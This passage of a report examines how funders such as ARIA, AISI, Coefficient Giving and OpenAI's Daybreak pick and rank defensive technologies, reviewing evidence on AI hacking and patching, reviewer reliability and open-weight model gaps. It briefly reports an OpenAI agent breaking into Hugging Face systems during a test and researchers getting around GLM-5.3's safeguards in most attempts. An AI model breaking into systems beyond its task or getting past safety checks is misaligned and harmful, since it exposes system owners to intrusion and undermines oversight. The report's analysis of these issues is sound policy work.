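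ARIA requires applicants to describe the component, the attacker it should withstand, the exact properties they will prove, and everything the proof leaves out. A checkable score requires much of the same information. ARIA then judges the importance of the target, how precisely the team has defined it, the use of AI, responsibility, the team, and the benefit to the UK.

None of these six criteria measures how much a project could help attackers. A reviewer could raise misuse under "responsibility", which covers ethical, legal and regulatory risks, and ARIA also screens proposals for national security risks. The omission probably does little harm here, since a login server with fewer flaws is of little use to an attacker. It matters more for the AI tools that teams develop during the project, because a failed proof can point to a flaw that someone could exploit.

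Other criteria may favor projects that protect fewer people. A team that could secure the same server more cheaply without AI would probably not win, because the call exists to test AI-assisted proofs. ARIA also normally wants more than half of the spending to be in the UK.

ARIA justifies the programme by estimating that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year, and that 30 to 40 percent of this comes from attacks on software alone, without tricks such as phishing. A robust solution would therefore be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, but that is the value of solving the whole problem. To compare two proposals, ARIA would need to know how much harm each proposed component would prevent, and applicants don't have to estimate this.

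ARIA doesn't rank the proposals either. Under its general rules (ARIA, 2024), reviewers score each proposal on each criterion and as a whole, but nobody adds or averages the scores. ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning they do very well on some criteria and less well on others. A programme director discusses the proposals with at least three other experts and recommends a portfolio, which the chief executive must approve. Directors must withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

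This process avoids rank reversals caused by a scoring formula, but outsiders can't easily tell why one project beat another. ARIA partly makes up for this by testing its choices quickly. Blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one week, and everyone then spends a week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout, so the defense doesn't benefit from being unfamiliar to its attackers.

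The call now accepts blue-team applications on a rolling basis, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave October 31, 2026 as a cut-off date. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency may make no awards in a given round. This rule is useful because the best project on a weak list may still not be worth funding.

### What other funders ask for

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. The government provided £5 million for grants of up to £200,000. In *Grants*, the institute asks for research that would not happen without the money, a criterion few funders mention.

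The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the 2025 round: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. An independent panel assessed the finalists, and each of the project's government, corporate and philanthropic backers could also apply its own criteria, which gives an unusual proposal several chances to find a supporter. None of the five criteria covers whether the research would make AI more capable in general, which would help attackers too. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, and according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

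Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, comes closest to publishing a ranking of technologies. It expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on May 11, asked for no more than 500 words at first, followed by an investigation of one to two months for selected projects. It divides technologies into two tiers:

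- The core priorities include masks and other protective equipment, air filters, disinfectant vapors, screening of DNA orders and safeguards for AI models.
- The lower tier includes rapid diagnostics, sequencing to detect unknown pathogens, germicidal ultraviolet light, adaptable vaccines and drugs, and microbial forensics, which traces a pathogen to its source.

Coefficient Giving doesn't publish scores or explain why it put each technology in its tier. Misuse isn't a stated criterion for applicants, but the tiers may reflect it, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from research on masks. The foundation also finds some projects itself rather than through open competitions, and it moved more staff time toward looking for important gaps after its AI governance call closed in January 2026.

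In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that by mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. He names four areas (biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people) and says they combine large near-term risks with the chance of immediate impact. He doesn't say how the foundation chooses between projects within an area.

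Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for security technology, offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $300,000. Staff review the proposals and send the strong ones to technical advisors. Foresight particularly welcomes decentralized systems that prevent "unhealthy concentration of control", which makes its priorities similar to Buterin's. It also wants AI tools that find software flaws, but doesn't say how it would weigh the help these tools could give attackers.

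Some programmes start before there is a technology to score. Entrepreneur First, an investor, runs a def/acc programme for people who want to start defensive companies, and it often backs founders before they have settled on a product. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, publishes plans for specific projects in its *Launch Sequence* so that others can fund and build them.

Gitcoin has often let small donors decide, through a method called quadratic funding. If the matching fund is large enough, a project receives

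total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's donation. A hundred donations of $1 bring a project $10,000, while a single donation of $100 brings it only $100. This rewards tools that many people already value, but a DNA screening system may have few fans among Gitcoin's donors. Owocki would also have evaluators check whether a successful product could be turned to offense, a question missing from the other funders' stated criteria.

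| Funder | Programme | Money | Who decides | Is help to attackers a stated criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Verified software, 2026 | £20 million | Programme director, with the chief executive's approval | No |
| AI Security Institute | Alignment Project, 2025 | More than £27 million awarded | Independent panel and individual backers | No |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity, 2026 | More than $100 million expected | Biosecurity team | No |
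| OpenAI Foundation | AI resilience, 2026 | More than $130 million being finalized | Not stated | No criteria published |
| Foresight Institute | Security technology, 2025 | $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year | Staff, with technical advisors | No |

### Daybreak: choosing defenders to equip

A funder can choose who gets an existing technology instead of choosing which technologies to build. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organizations use Daybreak, its AI models and products for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electricity grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security staff. The company wants them to use up the subsidized access within six months.

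This choice is easier in one respect because the tool is the same for everyone, so OpenAI mainly has to compare how much each organization would gain. A large bank may already find most of the flaws that Daybreak would, while a small water utility finds few. But the utility may be unable to repair the flaws Daybreak finds, so OpenAI also offers training and technical help. It is testing this combination with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies.

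In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI asks what an organization protects and how the credits would help it find, prioritize and fix flaws, but doesn't say how it compares the answers. OpenAI also has to decide who counts as a defender. The roughly 2,000 organizations and workspaces it had already approved include defense and law enforcement bodies, and on September 23 it offered the Ukrainian government access for protecting civilian infrastructure. A user who can find flaws in their own country's software can often find them in an enemy's, so checking users' identities doesn't show how they will use the tool.

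Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit may cost OpenAI much less than its face value, and recipients could become paying customers. OpenAI also had reasons to look responsible when it made the offer. One of its AI agents had broken into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

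A week before the offer, OpenAI and more than 100 other organizations signed an open letter asking AI companies to give defenders tools, funding and hands-on support. The letter's list of weaknesses includes old bugs, unpatched software, and weak passwords and logins (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). AI can help with many of these, but a utility might be safer with a second technician or better backups, and it can't buy either with Daybreak credits.

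### Heilmeier's questions and RAND's three measures

Funders who want more structure can use a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. Applicants explain in plain language what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about their approach and who would care if it worked. They also state the risks, the cost, the time needed and the midterm and final "exams" that would show success. The question about current practice helps funders establish a baseline, and the exams let them check what applicants promised, but the list has no question about what an attacker could do with the result.

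Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, quotes two questions from Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. The first is how long a rival major power would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it. The second is how long a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda in the early 2000s would need. Experts can answer each with a number and a range, and separate answers let a funder distinguish between two very different attackers. The funder would still have to ask how much damage the weapon could do.

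RAND went further in a process it designed for the US Air Force. Silberglitt, Cook and colleagues, in *Systematic Method for Prioritizing Investments in Game-Changing Technologies*, compare technologies by benefit, feasibility and life-cycle cost, which means the cost of developing, introducing and maintaining them. Analysts pick promising technologies, define a specific use for each and judge how well it would meet a particular military challenge. They then model or simulate the best candidates in realistic scenarios to estimate the benefit. For those that show an advantage, experts estimate feasibility:

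feasibility = confidence in solving the technical problems × confidence in solving the implementation problems

If experts are 80 percent confident that one problem can be solved and 50 percent confident about a second, multiplying the two gives a feasibility of 40 percent. The result can depend on how finely they divide the problems. Three problems at 80 percent confidence each give 51 percent, but six give 26 percent, so a team that lists its problems more thoroughly may make its technology look less feasible. Experts should therefore use the same level of detail for every technology.

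The last step is a chart that displays the three measures without combining them. RAND demonstrated it with six ways of defending air bases. A commander can see whether one option is better on all three measures or whether a larger benefit comes at a higher price, and nobody has to agree on weights first. The measures don't include how much an option would help adversaries, so an air force that expects rivals to copy its technology would need to add that.

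The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security used a modified version of Heilmeier's questions in *Technologies to Address Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018). The Center reviewed published research, interviewed experts, and selected 15 technologies for detecting outbreaks, diagnosing patients, making and delivering vaccines and drugs, and treating large numbers of people. It didn't give them an overall ranking.

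Several of the Hopkins team's 15 technologies belong to categories that Coefficient now puts in its lower tier, such as sequencing and new diagnostics. Masks and air filters, which Coefficient puts first, are missing from the 15. The two lists had somewhat different purposes, since the Hopkins team was looking for emerging technologies and Coefficient also funds stockpiling old ones. Even so, a donor would buy very different defenses depending on which list they followed.

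The review also shows why it is useful to ask separately about attackers. One of the 15 technologies it covers is vaccines that spread from person to person. They could protect people whom health workers can't reach, but research on making an engineered virus spread could also help an attacker start an epidemic.

### How much do reviewers agree?

Nearly all of these funders rely on people to read proposals, and there is good evidence that such readers often disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues imitated the US National Institutes of Health's review process by having 43 reviewers rate 25 real applications for cancer research. Two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of two different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a list of strengths and weaknesses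 into a number.

The reviewers' low agreement may partly reflect the sample, since all 25 applications were good enough to have won funding, some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, show that agreement can look close to zero when a study includes only strong proposals. Using real reviews of the full range of applications to two American organizations, they found reliability above 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. Reviewers can apparently tell good proposals from bad ones, but have much more trouble ranking the good ones.

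In *Are peer reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (2020), Jerrim and de Vries analyzed about 15,000 reviews of 4,000 social science proposals in Britain and found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores. A single negative review cut an otherwise well-rated proposal's chance of funding from around 55 percent to around 25 percent.

More reviewers would help. If the correlation between any two is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

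k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, averaging three reviewers' scores gives a reliability of 0.43, and averaging ten gives 0.71. To get more reviews, UKRI (2026), Britain's main public research funder, is having applicants to an AI call review one another's proposals. It expects faster, more consistent and more expert reviews, and reports positive results from earlier uses elsewhere. But applicants have a reason to mark down their competitors. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as overlooking the same route to misuse.

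A funder of defensive projects could use scores to remove weak proposals and then choose among the rest by judgment or, as some funders do, by lottery.

### The case for judgment, and its risks

A programme director can notice things that a ranked list leaves out. Two projects may be worth much more together, like the flaw-finding tool and the patch installer that jointly prevented 60 hospital shutdowns. A director can also spread the risk. If two projects each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent when their methods are unrelated, but only 50 percent when both depend on the same assumption. A ranked list could easily put two projects that share an assumption at the top, because reviewers would favour both for the same reasons.

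An ARIA director who believes in a fashionable method can fill a whole portfolio with it, because reviewers can object to a project but can't block it. ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules cover a director's ties to applicants, but not the director's attachment to an idea. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which might prefer research that makes their products easier to sell. Their money and expertise are useful, but somebody independent should be able to fund the research they would rather avoid.

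Funders can learn little about a project from the label "defensive". Moulange quotes Clifford's broad definition of def/acc: "it's about building the infrastructure for the future where our values win." Under that definition, almost any technology could qualify if its maker has good values. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, a product announcement from May 2026, has a heading about "supporting defensive acceleration". The product gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model. This may well help them, but the heading isn't evidence that it does. Owocki worries that some projects are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask", and says nobody has checked which ones live up to their claims.

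Formal scoring would produce numbers that others could dispute, though a biased director could still give biased scores. A reasonable compromise is to let directors choose the portfolio but require them to estimate in writing how much harm each project would prevent and how much it would help attackers.

### Moulange on getting tools into use

Moulange argues that people pay too little attention to what happens after they choose a technology. He describes defensive acceleration as three steps: choosing an important area and the technologies in it that favor defense, developing those technologies before the risky ones, and making sure that defenders benefit. In his view, people miss the last step most often. Researchers announce that an AI tool will speed up vaccine development and post the code online, without asking whether vaccine developers need it, whether it is better than what they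 already use, or whether they can get it to run.

He therefore wants funders to confirm that the intended users want a tool, give them early prototypes and measure how much the tool improves their work. He suggests randomized trials with expert defenders, similar to those that have tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. These trials would give funders evidence about how much tools help defenders, which hardly anyone measures now.

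Differences in adoption can easily outweigh a technology's rank. Suppose a tool would save a laboratory 100 days of work on a vaccine, but only 1 in 20 laboratories ever gets it running. A tool that saves 20 days and reaches half of them saves twice as much time on average, 10 days per laboratory instead of 5. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a real example of limited adoption, since a fix existed but millions of servers went without it.

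Running a project well doesn't make up for choosing the wrong one. Moulange thinks biology favors attackers, because pathogens copy themselves and cost far less to make than billions of vaccine doses. If so, a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally, such as AI for designing proteins, may do more harm the more widely it spreads.

He chooses microbial forensics as a clearly defensive technology and says it gives attackers no advantage. That may be too optimistic, because an attacker who had the software could use it to check whether a pathogen looks natural, just as a propagandist could test a story on a fake-news detector. Coefficient puts microbial forensics in its lower tier, so even funders who agree about execution would still have to decide whether to build it.

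## How well can AI-related technologies be ordered today?

Suppose a funder wants to rank six candidates: AI that finds software flaws, automated patching, formally verified software, detection and provenance of synthetic media, DNA synthesis screening, and biological design models. Formally verified software, which ARIA is funding, comes with proofs that a computer can check. Provenance systems attach a record of origin to a photo or recording, while detectors try to recognize fakes from the content alone.

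The table assumes that developers release each technology openly in 2027, that its users have ordinary skills and budgets, and that the attackers are criminal gangs or, in biology, a small group with no country to protect.

| Technology | Threat | Gain for defenders | Use to attackers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerability finding | Break-ins through software flaws | Large if somebody fixes the flaws | High, since attackers want the same flaws | Strong that it works, mixed on who gains more |
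| Automated patching | Break-ins through software flaws | Large if it also tests and installs the fixes | Low, though published fixes reveal flaws | Fairly good for writing patches, weak for installing them |
| Formally verified software | Break-ins through software flaws | Very large, but only for the components it covers | Very low | Weak for ordinary organizations |
| Detection and provenance of synthetic media | Impersonation, fraud and false news | Modest | Medium for detectors, low for provenance | Weak |
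| DNA synthesis screening | Deliberate epidemics | Possibly large if nearly all sellers take part | Low | Expert forecasts |
| Biological design models | Deliberate and natural epidemics | Possibly very large, through vaccines and drugs | Possibly very high | Expert ratings of danger, little on benefit |

The last column shouldn't count as a criterion. Weak evidence should widen the range of plausible ratings instead of lowering them.

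### AI agents on both sides

Most of the measurements concern software. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI agents against each other in 23 matches on a hacking-competition platform. In each match, two teams got identical computers with security flaws. For 15 minutes, one agent on each team attacked the opponent's computer while another defended its own team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. With two teams per match, the 23 matches gave 46 results for each role.

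| What counts as success | Share of 46 |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets in | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender patches a flaw and keeps every service running | 23.9% |
| The defender does both and no attacker gets in | 15.2% |

Defenders were clearly ahead when a single patch counted as a successful defense. They lost that lead when they also had to keep their services running, because some broke things while making repairs, for example by changing remote login settings unrelated to the flaw. Under the two stricter definitions of success, the difference between attack and defense was not statistically significant.

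That doesn't show that the two sides were equal, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the strictest definition runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. A hospital might also prefer a simpler definition, such as whether attackers got into a computer at all. They got into 13 of the 46, so 33, or 72 percent, had no intruder. Many attacks ran out of time, though, so luck probably kept attackers out of some of those 33.

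The setting favored defenders in some ways. They started with full control of their computers, whereas attackers had only an address, and real attackers have longer than 15 minutes. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the study ends with a call for defenders to adopt such software. The comparison is still useful because the result changed with the definition of success while the computers, the model and the time limit stayed the same.

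### Forty-four effects and no overall answer

Lohn took a broader approach in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage online, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then asked how better AI would affect each one. He listed 44 possible effects and concluded that cyberspace is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

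Several of these effects matter for the funder's list. AI will probably speed up patch writing, but organizations have usually taken much longer to install patches than vendors took to write them. An update can interrupt work or break another program, so Lohn sees more opportunity in AI that tests updates. AI could also clean up open-source code that nobody has time to check. That would probably help small organizations more than large ones, which already have skilled security teams.

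Mistakes often do more harm to defenders. A mistake by an attacker's agent may only waste one attempt, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong program could stop a hospital from admitting patients. Attackers might even trick the agent into doing this. On the other hand, defenders can run large models on their own computers and show them everything on the network. An attacker's agent has to work with whatever computing power it can use unnoticed, or exchange data with a distant server and risk detection.

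Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and a count of effects doesn't show how large any of them is. The list is more useful for defining the technologies to be ranked than for ranking them. For example, "automated patching" could mean a tool that writes fixes or one that also tests and installs them, and by Lohn's reasoning the second tool would be worth much more.

### Organizations that patch late

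Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that debates about the balance between attackers and defenders mostly describe companies like Google, which can adopt a new defense quickly. They worry more about "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

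Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because there were more vulnerable targets than skilled attackers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by doing much of the attackers' work, letting less skilled people take part, and making attacks harder to trace. They don't estimate how many more attacks to expect. Their forecast doesn't depend on AI helping attackers more than the best defenders, because an organization that adopts no new defenses would be worse off even if AI favored defense everywhere else.

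The American credit agency Equifax shows how hard adoption can be. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and within days its staff patched the systems they could find. They missed an old web application, and two months later attackers entered through it and stole records on about 148 million people. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching tools and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax hadn't acted on this in time. A patching tool can't fix a server that isn't in the inventory, so a grant for the tool alone might have achieved little.

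Recent results suggest that slow patching has become more dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour. The release containing a fix typically reached users 19 days after the fix became public. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code, for about $2,000 each. The Firefox test used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, which made it easier than attacking a real user.

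*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on the complete Firefox browser using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model broke into each of the six versions that Mozilla released from mid-September to late October, without using anything published after the version it was attacking. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project had cost more than $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about as much spending, so the Firefox result may not hold for other programs.

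These findings strengthen the case for technologies that prevent flaws, since attackers then have no fix to study. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages such as Rust, which rule out some common flaws. Formally verified software has the same advantage. Murphy and Stone doubt that most companies could verify their own software, but a company that can't could still benefit from verified components in products it buys.

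### Could defenders find nearly all the flaws?

Mozilla has made one of the strongest cases for optimism. Its *The zero-days are numbered* says that the industry used to aim only at making exploits very expensive, but that now "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla said it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI can find every flaw that a person could, and the number of flaws is finite, there may eventually be few left for attackers. This is the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe described.

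EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a later search by an OpenAI model had found 81 more flaws by November and suggested fixes for them. That is fewer than the 271 found earlier, as one would expect if flaws were getting scarcer. But the searches used different models and perhaps very different amounts of effort, and Mozilla keeps adding new code. The same model also built 948 working exploits for flaws in Linux, so it would be valuable to attackers as well as defenders.

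Optimists can add that defenders may use AI to attack their own products before releasing them. They can also point to a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This helps only organizations that monitor their networks.

The pessimists' best argument, made in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), is that attackers can afford to fail repeatedly, because each attempt costs little and a few successes are enough for a profit. AI also makes it worthwhile to attack niche or custom-built systems that used to require too much manual work. Unlike Firefox, which has a dedicated security team, a hospital's custom scheduling program may have had only one programmer, who has since retired. Mozilla may well be right about Firefox,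 but the pessimists currently have the better case for organizations like the hospital.

### Thinner evidence on biology and synthetic media

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. One study is limited evidence, though Moulange also thinks that biology favors attackers. The report treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

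Biological design models are the hardest of the six to score. A model like EVEScape, which predicts viral mutations, could help either defenders or attackers. The benefit may also come mainly from countering natural diseases and the harm from deliberate attacks, so the net benefit depends on how likely natural outbreaks and attacks are.

DNA synthesis screening gives attackers little help beyond what they can learn by testing which orders get through. Its benefit depends on how many sellers screen, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey doesn't show how large that benefit is, because its experts judged screening only in combination with other measures.

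Forgers can use a detector of synthetic media to test their fakes, as they could with Grover's detector. Provenance records help forgers less, but many genuine recordings won't have them, so a missing record is only weak evidence of forgery. Both technologies also have cheap substitutes, such as a telephone call to the real chief financial officer, which might have prevented the theft in the Hong Kong deepfake case.

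### Which pairs can a funder order?

Six technologies make 15 pairs. A funder can order one pair with some confidence under any reasonable weights, and four more if one condition holds.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ordered | Automated patching above an openly released flaw-finder |
| Ordered if open biological design models do more harm than good | Patching, verified software, provenance and DNA screening, each above design models |
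| Undecided | The other ten |

Patching tools rank above flaw-finding tools because they help defenders at least as much and help attackers no more. Several companies' models already find many flaws, so another flaw-finder adds less than a tool that gets known flaws fixed. Attackers can study published patches, but flaw-finders also lead to published patches, and attackers can use flaw-finders directly. This ranking assumes that the patching tool tests and installs its fixes, and that the organization has known flaws to fix. A tool that only writes patches might not rank above a flaw-finder.

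The four conditional pairs don't need weights either. If an open design model does net harm, it ranks below anything that does net good, however the funder weighs epidemics against stolen money. The biosecurity study somewhat supports that condition, but a model that greatly speeds up vaccines for natural diseases could do net good. Vulnerability finding isn't among the four because its open release might also do net harm, at least until slow organizations catch up.

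It is still unclear whether automated patching or verified software should rank higher, although both address the same threat. A proof protects a component more thoroughly and leaves attackers no patch to study, but automated patching can protect far more of the software people already use. The ranking depends on whether the funder wants to protect one login server that millions of people rely on or a thousand hospitals running old programs.

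Technologies that address different threats are even harder to rank. Suppose better tools against synthetic media would prevent 1 percent of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, or about $210 million. Suppose also that DNA screening would prevent a tenth of large human-caused outbreaks, that each outbreak would kill 100,000 people, and that the funder values a life at $10 million. The middle half of the experts in Parry and colleagues' study put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 between 0.005 percent and 1 percent. Screening would then be worth between $5 million and $1 billion a year, so it could rank above or below the media tools depending on which expert is right.

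### Changing the rank without changing the technology

Differential access means giving vetted defenders a capability before other people can get it. A developer can promote a fairly weak tool to everyone, offer a stronger one only to users who pass identity checks, or limit the most dangerous one to a handful of organizations. How much a technology helps attackers therefore depends partly on who can use it. Automated patching ranked above tools that find software flaws, and this was the only pair whose order had seemed settled. If only vetted defenders can use the flaw-finding tools, that order is no longer clear.

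The best-known example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had comparable models. This is impressive, but Anthropic is describing its own programme, and vulnerabilities still need to be fixed after they are found.

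Restrictions can also keep AI from people who need its help. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's models. Safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

One developer can't guarantee a head start for long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Riegler and colleagues note that by April 30 another developer's model was doing about as well on expert-level hacking tasks (71.4 percent against 68.6). That model was also closed, so its developer could still restrict it. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how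 people used or modified the model after release.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded in June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking AI from malicious users. This is probably true of any level of capability once an open model reaches it. But defenders can still benefit from getting each new level first, if they have enough time to use it.

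### How long is the head start?

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the gap using Epoch's index of cyber skills. GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. It hadn't yet matched Mythos Preview on the index, although Anthropic describes both models as strong at building complete exploits.

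Other estimates are somewhat shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months for models from earlier in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. The US government's CAISI, which also tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier. These groups used different tests and partly different models, so Epoch's longer estimate doesn't mean the gap is growing again.

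Suppose defenders need 4 weeks to get access to a new model, 8 weeks to find and fix flaws, and 12 weeks to install the fixes everywhere, or 24 weeks in total. If attackers get a comparable model after six and a half months, or about 28 weeks, the defenders finish four weeks ahead of them. If the gap is only four months, or about 17 weeks, attackers get the model seven weeks before the defenders finish. Speeding up installation would then help as much as delaying the attackers by the same amount of time.

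Even this may be too hopeful, because attackers don't need a model that can find a flaw if a weaker one can work it out from the published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The head start on a given flaw may therefore end the day its fix becomes public. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and Mozilla has moved to weekly updates.

### Scores that expire

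The same progress makes any ranking go out of date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of how long a hacking task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. Since 2024 that length has doubled about every 5.7 months, reaching roughly three hours for the best models tested in early 2026. If the trend continued, it would grow by a factor of 2.2 during a head start of six and a half months and by a factor of 18 over a two-year grant. A defense that looked strong against AI attackers when the funder approved it could therefore face much more capable ones by the end of the grant.

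Scores can also change without a new model. In the Lyptus study, giving one model five times as much text to work through raised the length of task it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes its rapid progress partly to better models and partly to better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. A rating of an AI tool should therefore specify the date, the model, its budget and the software around it.

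Balassone and colleagues' contests used Claude Sonnet 4, which was already far behind the best models by the spring of 2026. Newer agents would probably both attack and patch more successfully, but nobody can tell from the old results which success rate would rise more. A funder would have to run the contests again to find out.

Some scores should last longer than others. A correct proof that a program has a certain property remains valid however capable attackers become, although they may get around its assumptions. Screening for known dangerous DNA could lose value sooner if design models learn to produce harmful sequences unlike the known ones. The rank of DNA screening would then depend partly on whether anyone had released such a model, so a funder who supports both screening and design models should score them together.

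## What evidence would validate a ranking?

Different access rules could reverse the order of even the one pair of AI-related technologies whose ranking looked settled. A funder who wants to rely on a ranking method can try it on past technologies, but should also test it while using it. The table lists six tests, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What success would show | What would remain uncertain |
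|---|---|---|
| The same panel repeats its ranking | The ratings aren't mostly noise | Whether the panel repeated a mistake |
| Independent panels agree | The order doesn't depend on who sits on the panel | Whether the panels share a false assumption |
| Different methods agree | The order doesn't depend on one formula | Whether the methods use the same flawed data |
| The ranking predicts intermediate results, such as attackers' costs in trials | The raters understand how the technologies perform | Whether those results affect real harm |
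| The ranking predicts harm after deployment | The raters can foresee what happens | Whether the funding itself produced the result |
| The ranking leads to better choices than a simple rule or chance | The method is worth using | Whether it will work for other kinds of technology |

### Repetition and agreement

Much of the evidence on the easier tests comes from software security, where the most widely used scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It turns answers to a few questions about a flaw into a severity from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work, asking them to rate several flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated some of the same flaws again. Depending on the flaw, about 35 to 55 percent of them gave it a different severity. A careful grant panel might be more consistent, because the study deliberately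 used flaws that people argue about and a typical CVSS rating takes only five minutes. A funder should still check its panel's consistency, because a ranking that changes without new information is largely noise.

Independent panels also disagree a lot. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,705 Australian grant applications. With different reviewers, 59 percent of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost, and only 9 percent of all applicants would have won every time. Discussion doesn't necessarily reduce this disagreement. In another study it cites, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores agreed no better after the panels met than the averages of their members' scores had before.

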